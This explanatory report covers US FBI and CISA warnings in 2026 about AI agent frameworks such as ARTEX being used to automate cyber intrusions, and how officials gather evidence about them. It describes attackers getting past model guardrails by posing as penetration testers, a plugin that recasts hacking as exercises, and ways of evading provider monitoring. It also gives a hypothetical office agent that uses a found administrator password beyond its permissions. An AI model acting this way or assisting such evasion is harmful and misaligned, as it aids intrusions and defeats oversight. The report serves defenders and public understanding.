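# US government warnings about autonomous AI hacking, and how officials assess the threat

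## What autonomous AI hacking is and which US agencies watch for it

Autonomous AI hacking is the use of AI agents to break into computer systems with little step-by-step direction from a person. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, set up to pursue a goal by using tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. By the second half of 2026, criminals and state-backed groups were using ready-made attack software of this kind. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the government's civilian networks, issued public warnings about it that November and December.

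Warnings about autonomous AI hacking depend on judging whether an AI agent ran a given attack, how much of it people still directed, whether similar attacks are becoming more common, and what the next models will be able to do. No single agency makes all of these judgements, and the agencies work from different evidence.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion, or unauthorised entry into a computer system, usually takes several steps. The headings in the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a technical notice of 13 November, list these steps in their usual order and follow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

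The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out what the target has connected to the internet, such as websites, login pages and remote-access services. The next stage is initial access, when the attacker gets into the network through a software flaw, a stolen password or a supplier whose systems the target trusts. The attacker then establishes a foothold, a way back in that will still work if someone closes the original gap. The attacker may control only one minor account at this point, so the next step is privilege escalation, or gaining an administrator's rights. The attacker then repeats reconnaissance inside the network and moves from machine to machine towards the one they want, which is called lateral movement. If the aim is theft, the last stage is exfiltration, or copying data out of the network.

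Real attackers repeat stages, skip them or fail partway. An attack counts as a compromise if it gained access, even if the intruder stole nothing, and as an attempt if it did not. Counts that mix the two can be badly misleading, because one attacker can try to break into thousands of organisations in a day and fail every time.

Every stage of an intrusion gives defenders a chance to notice something. It also takes a human attacker time, much of it spent reading the last tool's output and deciding how to respond. Software that does the reading and deciding shortens the whole sequence. In its Cyber Strategy of September 2026, the FBI said AI tools were "compressing intrusion timelines" and lowering the barrier for less skilled attackers.

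### How an agentic framework works

The official name for this software, agentic offensive framework (AOF), comes from *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert CISA issued at the end of November 2026. The alert lists five examples. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source tool that its developer released in July 2026 for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

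The Hacker News describes a framework of this type as "attack software with a planner" in *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The operator types a goal in ordinary language. A language model splits the goal into smaller tasks and hands them to agents that specialise in work such as scanning or testing logins. Each agent issues commands to conventional security tools, and the model reads their text output to choose the next step. The cycle repeats until the agents reach the goal, run out of options or are stopped by an operator.

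The reading step separates these frameworks from older automation. Attackers have used scripts and scanners for decades, but a script follows fixed instructions and either stops or continues regardless when a system responds unexpectedly. An agent that receives an error message can alter the request and try again. It can also test a password it finds in a file on other systems, without waiting for a person to notice it. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government and Private Sector* (2026), the FBI's public announcement of 5 December, lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials among the common characteristics of agent behaviour.

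The ARTEX framework contains no AI model of its own. According to the FBI, it connects to outside models, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Chinese models such as DeepSeek. An operator can therefore switch to a better model without rebuilding the rest. A company hosting the model may also receive part of the attack as ordinary customer traffic, which would let it see activity that the victim cannot.

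Because the planning takes computing time but little human attention, one operator can run the same cycle against many targets at once. CISA says the frameworks mainly increase the number of organisations under attack and the variety of routes attackers try, while attackers' methods and the weaknesses they target stay the same.

### Degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" can describe very different arrangements, which can usefully be sorted by who makes the decisions. In the following invented examples, the target is always a parcel company's customer database, so only the division of labour changes.

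1. AI as adviser. An attacker who is stuck asks a chatbot what an error message from the company's server means. The attacker reads the explanation, decides what to do and types every command.
2. AI doing single tasks. The attacker has a model write a convincing email to the company's staff in four languages and, after breaking in, has it sort 40,000 stolen files by value. A person carries out everything in between.
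3. AI running most of the attack under a human. The attacker gives a framework the company's name and the instruction to obtain customer records. Agents scout, break in and move through the network. The attacker looks in twice, tells them to ignore one server and collects the data.
4. AI acting with no human attacker. An employee of the parcel company asks an office agent to finish a delivery report. The agent lacks permission to open the database, finds an administrator's password in an old document and uses it. Nobody wanted a break-in.

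The late-2026 warnings mostly concern level 3, which covers both operators who approve each major step and those who give one instruction and leave the software to run. The FBI describes ARTEX as capable of running with "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". The Hacker News, summarising the campaigns on record by early December, reported that people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs. Both can be true, since an attacker may supervise a tool that could run without supervision. Treating the tool's capabilities as a description of the attacks would therefore overstate how autonomous the attacks were.

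The scale measures control and is a poor guide to skill or damage. A person using a chatbot at level 1 may steal more than a clumsy framework at level 3. An attack can also change levels between stages, for instance when agents do the scouting and a person takes over after the break-in. To place a case on the scale, an analyst has to ask who made particular decisions, such as picking the victim and choosing what to take.

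A separate difficulty at Level 4 is that there may be no culprit to find. In a 17 November letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators reported that major US banks had found unauthorised AI agents in customer accounts. The banks sometimes could not tell whether an agent was working for the customer or was a "rogue actor".

### Which agency does what

The FBI investigates significant cyber incidents and leads what officials call threat response under Presidential Policy Directive 41, which divides up the government's work after such incidents. Its agents collect evidence, look for other victims of the same attackers and seek ways to disrupt those attackers. The FBI strategy also bases the bureau's authority on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes computer intrusion a crime, and Executive Order 12333, which covers counterintelligence, the work of detecting and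 stopping foreign spies. The bureau can thus treat one intrusion as both a crime and espionage, which is useful when thieves and foreign governments use the same framework and investigators do not yet know which of them they are facing.

The strategy has four pillars: acting against attackers, supporting victims, building partnerships and improving the bureau's own capabilities. Two of its plans are directly relevant to AI-run attacks. The FBI intends to share the technical traces of attacks automatically, to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours and then to minutes. It also intends to adopt agentic AI. It lists uses for AI tools including sorting large datasets, analysing malicious software and helping to establish who was behind an attack, with humans reviewing the work. The strategy sets no deadline for either plan.

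CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian departments shut intruders out of their networks, while the FBI pursues whoever sent them. CISA's November alert reports incidents in three groups that it serves: federal civilian agencies, state and local governments (with tribal and territorial ones), and critical infrastructure such as power and water. CISA can issue binding operational directives to federal civilian agencies, such as directive 26-04 on how to decide which security updates to install first, but it can offer a water company only advice and help. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, added to this work in June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order requires CISA and several White House offices to issue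 new directives, expand the use of AI in defence and extend cyber services to states, localities and infrastructure operators.

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from communications, so it may learn of an attack from the attackers' communications before any victim does. It also protects national security systems, the networks that carry classified information or support military and intelligence work. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 also has the NSA lead a classified process that measures the hacking ability of AI models to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Companies may voluntarily submit these models for government review before release.

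The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) collects little intelligence itself. It coordinates the 18 parts of the intelligence community and combines what they know into joint assessments. In a 2025 fact sheet, the ODNI said its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center was redundant because the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments, already followed cyber threats. It moved the center's core functions into the council and a coordinating directorate, and estimated that this would save $10 million a year. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, published the opposing argument that the plan risked a return to the years before the attacks of September 2001, when agencies kept intelligence to themselves. The ODNI website listed no cyber center among its units in August 2026.

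The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that he has also been acting national cyber director since November, and will head the White House office for cyber policy until Kirsten Davies is confirmed. He therefore oversees both the assessment of the threat and the policy response to it for now.

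The fifth body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models and does not investigate attacks. Older documents call it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but by November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre's NIST page describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and lists cybersecurity as the first example. The centre also assesses foreign systems, such as the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A draft NIST guide, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers measuring "uplift", or how much a model's help improves what people can do.

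The NSA runs classified tests and CAISI runs unclassified ones, but the division of work between them is not entirely clear. In July the Congressional Research Service noted that Executive Order 14409 left unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing benchmarks. The same order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for information on AI-related weaknesses and threats, with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director taking part. Some overlap is unavoidable. The FBI's strategy, for example, describes attribution (identifying an attacker) as strongest when the bureau combines its evidence with that of intelligence agencies, foreign partners, private companies and victims.

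### Kinds of official warning

The late-2026 warnings came in three kinds of document. One is the FLASH, a technical notice from the FBI to people who defend networks. It describes the attackers' methods, which analysts classify as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and lists indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a network address or file name that suggest an attack. The November notice on ARTEX is a FLASH marked TLP:CLEAR, a label from a colour code for sensitive information that means anyone may pass the notice on.

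A CISA alert is usually shorter and gets to recommended actions sooner. The one on agentic frameworks describes the threat in two paragraphs, then lists defensive steps and links to reports from other governments, Google and Microsoft. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which also takes reports from victims, issues public service announcements. These are in principle for everyone, but the one of 5 December contains more than a hundred network addresses and detailed advice on cloud administration. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, noted that it was mainly for businesses and government agencies.

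The FBI also produces joint cybersecurity advisories with intelligence agencies, and Skinner's report mentions a joint statement on encryption in which the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office tried to calm the public. All of these differ from CISA's directives, which federal civilian agencies must obey, and from intelligence assessments, in which analysts judge how likely something is and how confident they are.

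### Why the documents say "super intelligence"

The FBI's December announcement uses the term "SI-enabled" (super intelligence-enabled) attacks. The wording comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the change applies to new documents and does not alter existing statutes, regulations or contracts.

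The order defines SI using the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition would include an email spam filter. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser received 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Until Congress enacts one, the change of name does not affect the range of technology that federal law covers.

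The new use of "superintelligence" causes confusion because the word already had a meaning. Giella (2026) pointed out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that researchers and AI companies generally use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The White House defends the new usage as a better description of what the technology can now do. In *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) found experts who considered it more aspirational than accurate.

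Federal agencies still use both terms. Giella found both on the State and Energy department websites. The FBI's strategy, from the same month as the order, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout, while its November and December notices use "SI". Anyone searching for federal documents on the subject needs to search for both terms.

The misreading could be serious in a threat warning, because "SI agents" sounds like a claim that attackers control something smarter than any human. The agents in the FBI's November notice run on language models that anyone can rent or download. Analysts who examined attackers' copies of ARTEX most often found DeepSeek's Flash models, which attackers favoured partly because they were cheap.

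## What the FBI and CISA have warned about attacks under way

In December 2024 the FBI published *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, a public notice about scams that did not cover AI breaking into computers. It described criminals who used AI to write messages for romance and investment scams, forge driving licences and copy a relative's voice for a call asking for urgent help. Because each scheme depended on deceiving a person, the FBI advised people to agree on a secret word with their family, look for misshapen hands in pictures, and hang up and ring back.

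In 2024 the FBI said that AI cut the time and effort criminals needed to deceive their targets. Almost exactly two years later, in 2026, it published an announcement on AI agents that carry out much of an intrusion themselves, and said much the same about breaking into networks.

### Notices between 2024 and the autumn of 2026

The FBI also continued to warn regularly about fraud. In May 2025 it warned that impostors were posing as senior US officials, partly through AI-generated voice messages. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), an update from that December, traced the activity back to 2023 and described how the impostors contacted officials' relatives and acquaintances. In July 2026 the FBI described scammers who posed as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, promoted the scheme with AI-generated videos and targeted people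 who had already lost money to fraud.

In May 2026, US, British and Australian agencies issued guidance on the risk of organisations installing AI agents carelessly. Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reported that the agencies feared hackers could misuse or breach a company's own agents. CISA advised against giving such agents unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. In a joint statement, which NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* dated to 22 June, US and allied intelligence agencies forecast how AI might soon help attackers.

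The August warning about factory and utility equipment more closely resembled the later ones. The NSA issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. It concerned programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run machinery such as pumps and production lines. Attackers were searching the internet for poorly protected controllers in the United States and using AI to write scripts for getting into them, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The sectors they targeted most included energy, water, chemicals and food.

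This is level 2 on the scale of autonomy described earlier, because AI wrote the tools and people used them. The agencies report the scanning and the scripts as fact, but write that they "assess" the activity is "likely" reconnaissance in preparation for disrupting infrastructure. The November and December warnings contain less of this qualifying language, although they make larger claims about AI.

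### The FBI notice on ARTEX, 13 November

According to The Hacker News, the FLASH of 13 November was the FBI's first warning about ARTEX. The FBI reported that various attackers had used the tool against organisations around the world since at least August. It listed ten sectors, including finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and law.

The summary highlights two campaigns. In one, attackers seeking money stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The other reached customers of ConnectWise, an IT management software company, through its cloud backup service.

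A table in the FLASH sorts the observed activity by stage of intrusion. In one entry, the intruders catalogued more than 110,000 items in a Windows network's directory, which holds records of users and machines. In another, they looked for computers that lacked a particular security product. The FBI also found that ARTEX was good at exploiting systems that their owners tend to neglect, such as supplier portals, old services and applications built by separate business units.

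The figure news reports repeated most often was that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The Hacker News attributes the same figure to Microsoft, which was describing several attacks by Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group, in the ConnectWise campaign. The FLASH gives the same numbered reference for the three-hour figure and for ConnectWise, so the FBI probably took it from Microsoft's account of that one group. The figure is good evidence that such speed is possible, but it doesn't show what is typical. It also covers only the time to privileged access, which attackers may gain well before they steal any data. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, slightly overstated the figure in reporting that, according to the FBI, ARTEX could complete an entire hack in a few hours.

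The FLASH gives numbered references for most of its factual claims, and at least some of them cite research that companies had already published. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) identified the security firm Censys as the source for the number of ARTEX installations visible online. Using company research is reasonable, since companies often see attacks before the government does. But when the same claim appears in a company's blog and in the FLASH, both may rest on the same evidence.

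The FBI gives no levels of confidence in the summary, and it puts what ARTEX has done and what it might do under a single heading, "Observed Capabilities and Potential Uses". The bureau writes there that agents had shown they could tamper with the systems a company uses to distribute iPhone apps. A few lines later, it writes that attackers "can" use ARTEX to get from a small supplier into a large customer's network. Only the first statement rests on something agents did, but a hurried reader could easily take both as reports of attacks.

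The FLASH appeared during a run of technical failures, and some people suspected a connection. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quoted an FBI official who saw no apparent link between ARTEX and recent problems, including an Outlook outage, trouble on the NSA's internal network and a nationwide halt to flights. The FBI said on X that it had released the advisory because the end of the year was approaching and Americans needed to protect themselves. It did not cite a new attack as the reason for the timing.

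### The history of ARTEX

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The FBI dates the release to July 2026, but Greig's report gives August. Within ten weeks the project had between 1,500 and 2,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark a project. Stars measure interest, and many may have come from security professionals or curious people.

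Attackers were using ARTEX by August. It became widely known in late September, when a wave of attacks hit South Korean banks. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) counted at least nine banks that had said they were targets or that local media had named as targets. On 7 October, the US security firm CrowdStrike said the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China who had used ARTEX with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

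The developer, Autumn-27, responded the next day in a statement on GitHub, writing that ARTEX was meant to help organisations test their own security. Autumn-27 opposed any illegal use and denied responsibility for it. The developer also said they would stop maintaining ARTEX, release no more public versions and no longer share the code. The GitHub page then disappeared.

Withdrawing the code did little to stop its spread, because people had already made copies. The FBI found ARTEX still circulating in archived copies, versions adapted for particular countries or languages, and forks, which are separate versions that other programmers maintain. It also mentions a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Cox spoke to several people who were offering the tool for anyone to download six weeks after its author withdrew it. According to The Hacker News, most of the ARTEX control panels that researchers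 later found exposed online first appeared after the withdrawal.

### The models that run ARTEX

ARTEX can also run on GLM, Grok and Kimi, but attackers favoured DeepSeek's Flash models, partly for their low price. According to the FBI, these models also offer a good balance of abilities and showed no observable guardrails when attackers presented the work as penetration testing. Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests.

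A user's claim to be doing penetration testing is hard for any model to judge, because an authorised tester and an attacker may send exactly the same request and the model cannot see the tester's contract. Price matters because an agent calls its model after almost every step, and an attacker may have agents working on many targets at once. A slightly weaker model that costs much less can therefore be the better buy.

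Some attackers avoid paying for the computing their AI agents use. Greig reported an Amazon investigation of groups with links to China that used ARTEX to steal login credentials for AI services. The groups then charged the computing to the stolen accounts while their agents hunted for more credentials.

The popularity of the Flash models suggests that these attacks did not depend on the most capable AI available. But this evidence comes only from copies of ARTEX that analysts could examine, and attackers who hid their systems better may have chosen different models.

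The boldest claim in the FLASH is that ARTEX enables attackers with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets at once. This is plausible because the operator can state a goal in ordinary language and leave the commands to the agents. There is less evidence that beginners have done it. The Hacker News names two groups among the users, Storm-0940 and the China-based Vapor Panda, and neither appears to be a novice. CrowdStrike's suspect in South Korea, apparently one person, is closer to the FBI's description, but the suspect's age and country don't show how skilled they are.

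To show that ARTEX had turned a beginner into a capable attacker, investigators would have to identify the operator and find out what that person could do without it. The FLASH summary describes no case in which they did this. There is better support for the FLASH's statement that small groups can now run more intrusions at once than before.

### The CISA alert, 30 November

By November, CISA had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" in the United States involving agentic offensive frameworks, according to the alert. The incidents affected federal, state and local government and critical infrastructure. The alert names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as examples of the frameworks. Canada's cyber agency contributed to the text.

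CISA's alert is stronger evidence of attacks on US government networks than the FLASH, because CISA responded to these incidents itself, while the FLASH mentions government only as one sector in a worldwide list. CISA says without qualification that the incidents involved agentic frameworks. It does not explain how it reached that conclusion or how much of each attack the agents carried out, so "involving" could describe a framework that only scanned a website before a person took over.

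The alert is also vague about quantity. "Numerous" could mean forty incidents in town halls and one in a federal department, or the reverse. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson, when asked, declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. CISA may have good reasons to withhold an exact figure, which could show attackers how many of their intrusions it had noticed. But without one, outsiders cannot compare November with any later month.

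The alert also doesn't give a starting date for the period it describes. "As of November 2026" marks the end of that period, which could have begun well before ARTEX was released. The Hacker News was already covering attackers' use of HexStrike in September 2025.

Reporters have tried to supply details missing from the alert. Greig listed recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, and at the CIA, the FBI and other bodies. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, reported links between ARTEX and breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT. The alert mentions none of these cases. Some may be among CISA's incidents, but people with ordinary tools could just as well have carried out a breach that became public in the same weeks as the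 alert.

### The FBI announcement, 5 December

The public service announcement (I-120526-PSA) extends the FBI's warning beyond ARTEX, which it presents as part of a "broader shift" to attacks that AI largely automates. The FBI says such campaigns began in October or earlier and reports them worldwide in several critical infrastructure sectors, "including government and law enforcement". The November list did not include law enforcement.

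Much of the announcement explains how to recognise the attacks. Signs of ARTEX include sudden bursts of network traffic, new accounts created within seconds, and the word "artex" in file names or in the label a program sends to identify itself to a website. The FBI based these details on its investigations and on reports it received. It says the signs "may" appear, and warns that attackers can replace the label with something reassuring such as "authorized". Defenders who rely on the obvious signs will therefore catch careless users of ARTEX more often than careful ones.

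The announcement also lists network addresses that the FBI connected with the attackers. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, counted 102. The activity that the FBI associates with these addresses is mostly scouting and login testing. It includes searches for sign-in pages, attempts to log in to many accounts with common passwords, and saved replies from websites telling the visitor to sign in first, which are traces of attempts that had not yet succeeded.

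That is narrower than the announcement's opening, where the FBI says attackers are using AI to streamline "multiple phases" of intrusions, from reconnaissance to data theft. Both statements can be accurate, because investigators may have seen AI used in the later phases elsewhere, but the published indicators mainly support the claim about the early phases. Constantin's report went further than the FBI, stating that the tools automate every step.

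The FBI gives no figures to support its claim of a "broader shift". It also says automated attacks are "becoming more frequent", but gives no count or earlier period for comparison. Skinner noted that the FBI did not identify the targeted government or law enforcement agencies or the people responsible, and that it announced no arrests or charges.

### How the three warnings compare

| | FBI FLASH, 13 November | CISA alert, 30 November | FBI announcement, 5 December |
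|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | ARTEX | Agentic offensive frameworks, with five examples | AI-run attacks in general, especially with ARTEX |
| Start of the activity | At least August 2026 | No date | At least October 2026 |
| Targets | Ten sectors worldwide, including government | US federal civilian agencies; state, local, tribal and territorial governments; critical infrastructure | Critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement |
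| Number of incidents | No total, but figures for two campaigns | "Numerous" | No total |
| Stated basis | Numbered references, some to company research | Incidents that CISA observed and responded to | FBI investigations and reports to the FBI |
| Attempts and compromises | Distinguishes them for some activity | No distinction | No consistent distinction |

The FBI does not explain why its later document gives the later start date. Most likely, the August date refers to any malicious use of ARTEX that the bureau knew of, and the October date to the campaigns behind the December announcement. Both dates could also be true of a campaign that began in August, because "since at least" means only that it began no later than the date given. Anyone who read only the December announcement could still conclude that AI-run attacks began in October, although the FBI had already traced some to the summer.

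The FLASH does not always distinguish attempts from compromises, which makes more difference to how serious the threat looks. In one entry, for example, it says that intruders tried to reach the servers that control a Windows network and that security software blocked them. But the distinction is unclear even for a headline figure. One copy of the FLASH says the ConnectWise attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas on a cloud service. The text reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers instead to "attempted sign-ins" at the same number of tenants, which agrees with The Hacker News' summary of Microsoft's findings.

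Under one wording, attackers gained access to more than 2,000 organisations in a single campaign, while under the other they tried to break into that many and succeeded at an unknown number. CISA's "numerous incidents" and the FBI's "campaigns targeting organizations" leave it similarly unclear how many attacks succeeded overall. The three documents establish that attackers were using AI agents against US government bodies by November 2026, and that some intrusions with ARTEX succeeded. They do not give the number of successes or the share of attempts that failed.

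### The Countershift campaign

On 30 November, the same day as CISA's alert, the FBI started a 90-day defence campaign called Countershift. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) reported that it would run until 1 March and involve all 55 FBI field offices, with expertise from CISA and the NSA. Help is open to utilities, banks, police departments, county governments and businesses of any size. Otto says the campaign builds on Operation Winter Shield, an earlier FBI effort to raise awareness of Chinese threats.

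Countershift has six themes. The one closest to the warnings is defence "at machine speed", which means using AI to stop automated break-ins. Three others concern stolen passwords and keys inside software, malicious code hidden in updates from trusted companies, and security controls for an organisation's own AI systems. The fifth covers keeping essential services running during an attack. The sixth, like the 2024 fraud notice, concerns people who pose as job applicants, employees or suppliers, often with the help of AI, to get access to real accounts.

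In a video introducing the campaign, Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, repeated that attackers using ARTEX had gone from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Otto pointed out that the announcement did not indicate how common this was. According to Greig, Canadian officials have also handled incidents that moved this quickly. Microsoft may therefore not be the only source of evidence for this speed, although the Canadian cases could overlap with those it described.

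The campaign is also meant to get information to the FBI sooner. Caputo reported that most businesses deal with their local field office only after an attack, and by then attackers using AI may already have moved on to other targets. Leatherman asked organisations to get in touch as soon as they suspect an intrusion: "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others".

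## How reports of AI-run attacks reach officials

Much of what the FBI knows about intrusions comes from people outside the bureau, which is why Leatherman wants them to call early. If an attacker uses a framework against the parcel company from the earlier examples, the company's logs will record the incoming requests and any unusual account activity. Its cloud provider can see the sign-ins, and perhaps similar ones at forty other customers. The firm hosting the language model has the attacker's instructions but may not know whose network they concern. An intelligence agency may have intercepted messages about the plan. Officials have to collect this information from each source, and many of the sources can choose whether to share it.

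### Victims

An organisation can report an intrusion to CISA, to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center or to its local FBI office. The FBI also finds compromised organisations through its own intelligence collection and often warns them before they notice anything.

Victims can record how fast the requests came and what the intruder accessed, but they usually cannot see which model the attacker used, what instructions it received or how often a person stepped in. Some victims miss the intrusion entirely. In the ConnectWise campaign, attackers signed in as applications that customers had already approved. In *FBI ARTEX Alert*, Todd cites a software executive's warning that Microsoft's sign-in service logs applications separately from people, so a security team that watches only people's accounts could overlook these sign-ins.

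The information officials receive also depends on what they ask for. At the end of one joint advisory, the FBI and its partners ask for the date, time and place of an incident, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment used, the organisation's name and a contact. None of these details would prompt a victim to mention AI. For ARTEX, the FBI asked more specific questions. According to Todd, it wants to hear about connections from victims' networks to AI services, software that relays requests to AI models, and unusual bills for tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for.

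These traces are useful but appear only in some attacks. The victim's network connects to an AI service if the attacker runs agents from inside it, and the victim's AI bill rises if the attacker has stolen its account. An attacker who runs the agents elsewhere and pays for the model leaves neither trace, so the victim may report the attack as an ordinary break-in.

Victims can also destroy evidence when they rush to recover. The FBI advised ConnectWise customers against deleting the affected applications as a first response, because the settings could help investigators. CISA recommends keeping logs on a separate, protected system and rehearsing how to save copies of disks and memory.

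### CISA and the intelligence agencies

CISA sees civilian federal networks most closely. Its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme gathers data on their devices and users, and federal guidelines from 2017 gave agencies one hour to report an incident once their security staff identified it. CISA does not have the same view of military and intelligence networks. It relies largely on requests for help to learn what is happening on the networks of towns, states and private utilities.

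Defenders who monitor their systems also have trouble telling AI from other software. CISA tells them to look for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, but a conventional script can produce all of these.

Intelligence agencies may intercept attackers' messages, which could show things the victim's logs don't record, such as who chose the target or whether an operator was watching while the agents worked. But these agencies concentrate on foreign governments and the groups that work for them, so they may never notice a lone criminal with a copy of ARTEX. They also often keep their findings secret to protect their methods.

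Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a 2026 presidential memorandum that sets up a programme for authorised private companies to conduct operations against foreign cybercriminals. Under the programme, a group is a permissible target unless intelligence agencies can provide clear evidence that it is tied to a foreign government, so a gap in this intelligence could expose a government-linked group to these operations.

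### Security and cloud companies

Microsoft runs the sign-in service that many organisations use, so it can see one attacker targeting several of them, while a single victim sees only the activity against itself. Todd reports that between 10 and 14 October, Microsoft logged more than 151,000 attempts by Storm-0940 to sign in to 327 accounts at eight organisations, and every attempt failed. The successful intrusion began on 15 October with stolen credentials for ConnectWise's applications.

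CrowdStrike sees what happens on computers that run its software. According to the FBI notice, the intruders made a list of Windows machines without the company's Falcon sensor, which in effect showed them where CrowdStrike could not watch them.

Censys scans the public internet and can find ARTEX control panels that their operators have left visible. The scan can count these panels but does not show whether their operators attacked anyone, or whom. Some operators may be security staff testing their employer's systems. The count does not include panels behind a firewall.

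Todd reports that the security firm Check Point examined the databases of ten exposed ARTEX servers, which included the campaigns' spending on AI models. Attackers' records like these can contain information that no victim could know. But ten servers are equal to less than 1% of the number of hosts that Censys counted in November, and attackers who leave a database open are probably more careless than most.

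The companies can identify a tool more easily than they can identify who used it. Microsoft cautioned that many unrelated groups use ARTEX, so finding it in a network is of little help in identifying who is responsible.

### AI companies and the models they cannot monitor

A company that hosts a model can see an attacker's requests and the model's replies. These records can reveal a false cover story. For example, the attackers in a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025 posed as a legitimate security firm, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

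Each AI company sees only the work its own models do. If an ARTEX operator switches to another company's model halfway through an attack, each company sees only a fragment, which may look harmless. If the operator uses a stolen account, the requests appear under a genuine customer's name. Resellers can also obscure who sent a request, because they can pass many people's requests through a single account.

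Attackers can avoid this monitoring by using a downloadable model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The attacker's requests go to a machine the attacker controls, so the developer receives no record of them, has no account to close and cannot apply filters. The attacker can also alter the model so that it stops refusing requests. If the attacker rents the machine, the cloud company may notice heavy computing but will not normally read the prompts.

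Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, said in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) that users of Russian-language forums were looking for "uncensored AI models" to power AI hacking frameworks. Others were asking for tutors or offering to work for free to learn. Gray expects sellers to offer hosted attack services and charge per use. Such services would make the frameworks easier to use but would also put many attackers' records in one place, where investigators might be able to seize them.

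Models that a foreign company hosts fall between these cases. If an attacker uses DeepSeek's own service in China, DeepSeek may have records of the attack, but US officials cannot count on getting them.

Reports from AI companies tend to cover attackers the companies caught using hosted models. A drop in these reports could mean that attacks had fallen, or that attackers had switched to running models on their own machines. Officials would have to examine victims' networks to tell which.

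### Allied governments

Other governments investigate attacks in their own countries, so their work is a valuable check on US findings. Otto reports that in late November Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed, for the first time, attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion. The attacks affected organisations in at least two sectors, including operators of critical infrastructure.

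Italy's cybersecurity agency gave a more detailed account of attackers it had observed using DeepSeek Harness, a framework other than ARTEX, with a plugin that instructed the model to treat hacking tasks as exercises. One agent assigned work and reviewed the results, while five others handled jobs such as gathering information, finding flaws and keeping access. According to the agency, the agents worked in parallel without human help and compromised large numbers of systems within hours. This supports the FBI's later claim that the shift to automated attacks goes beyond ARTEX.

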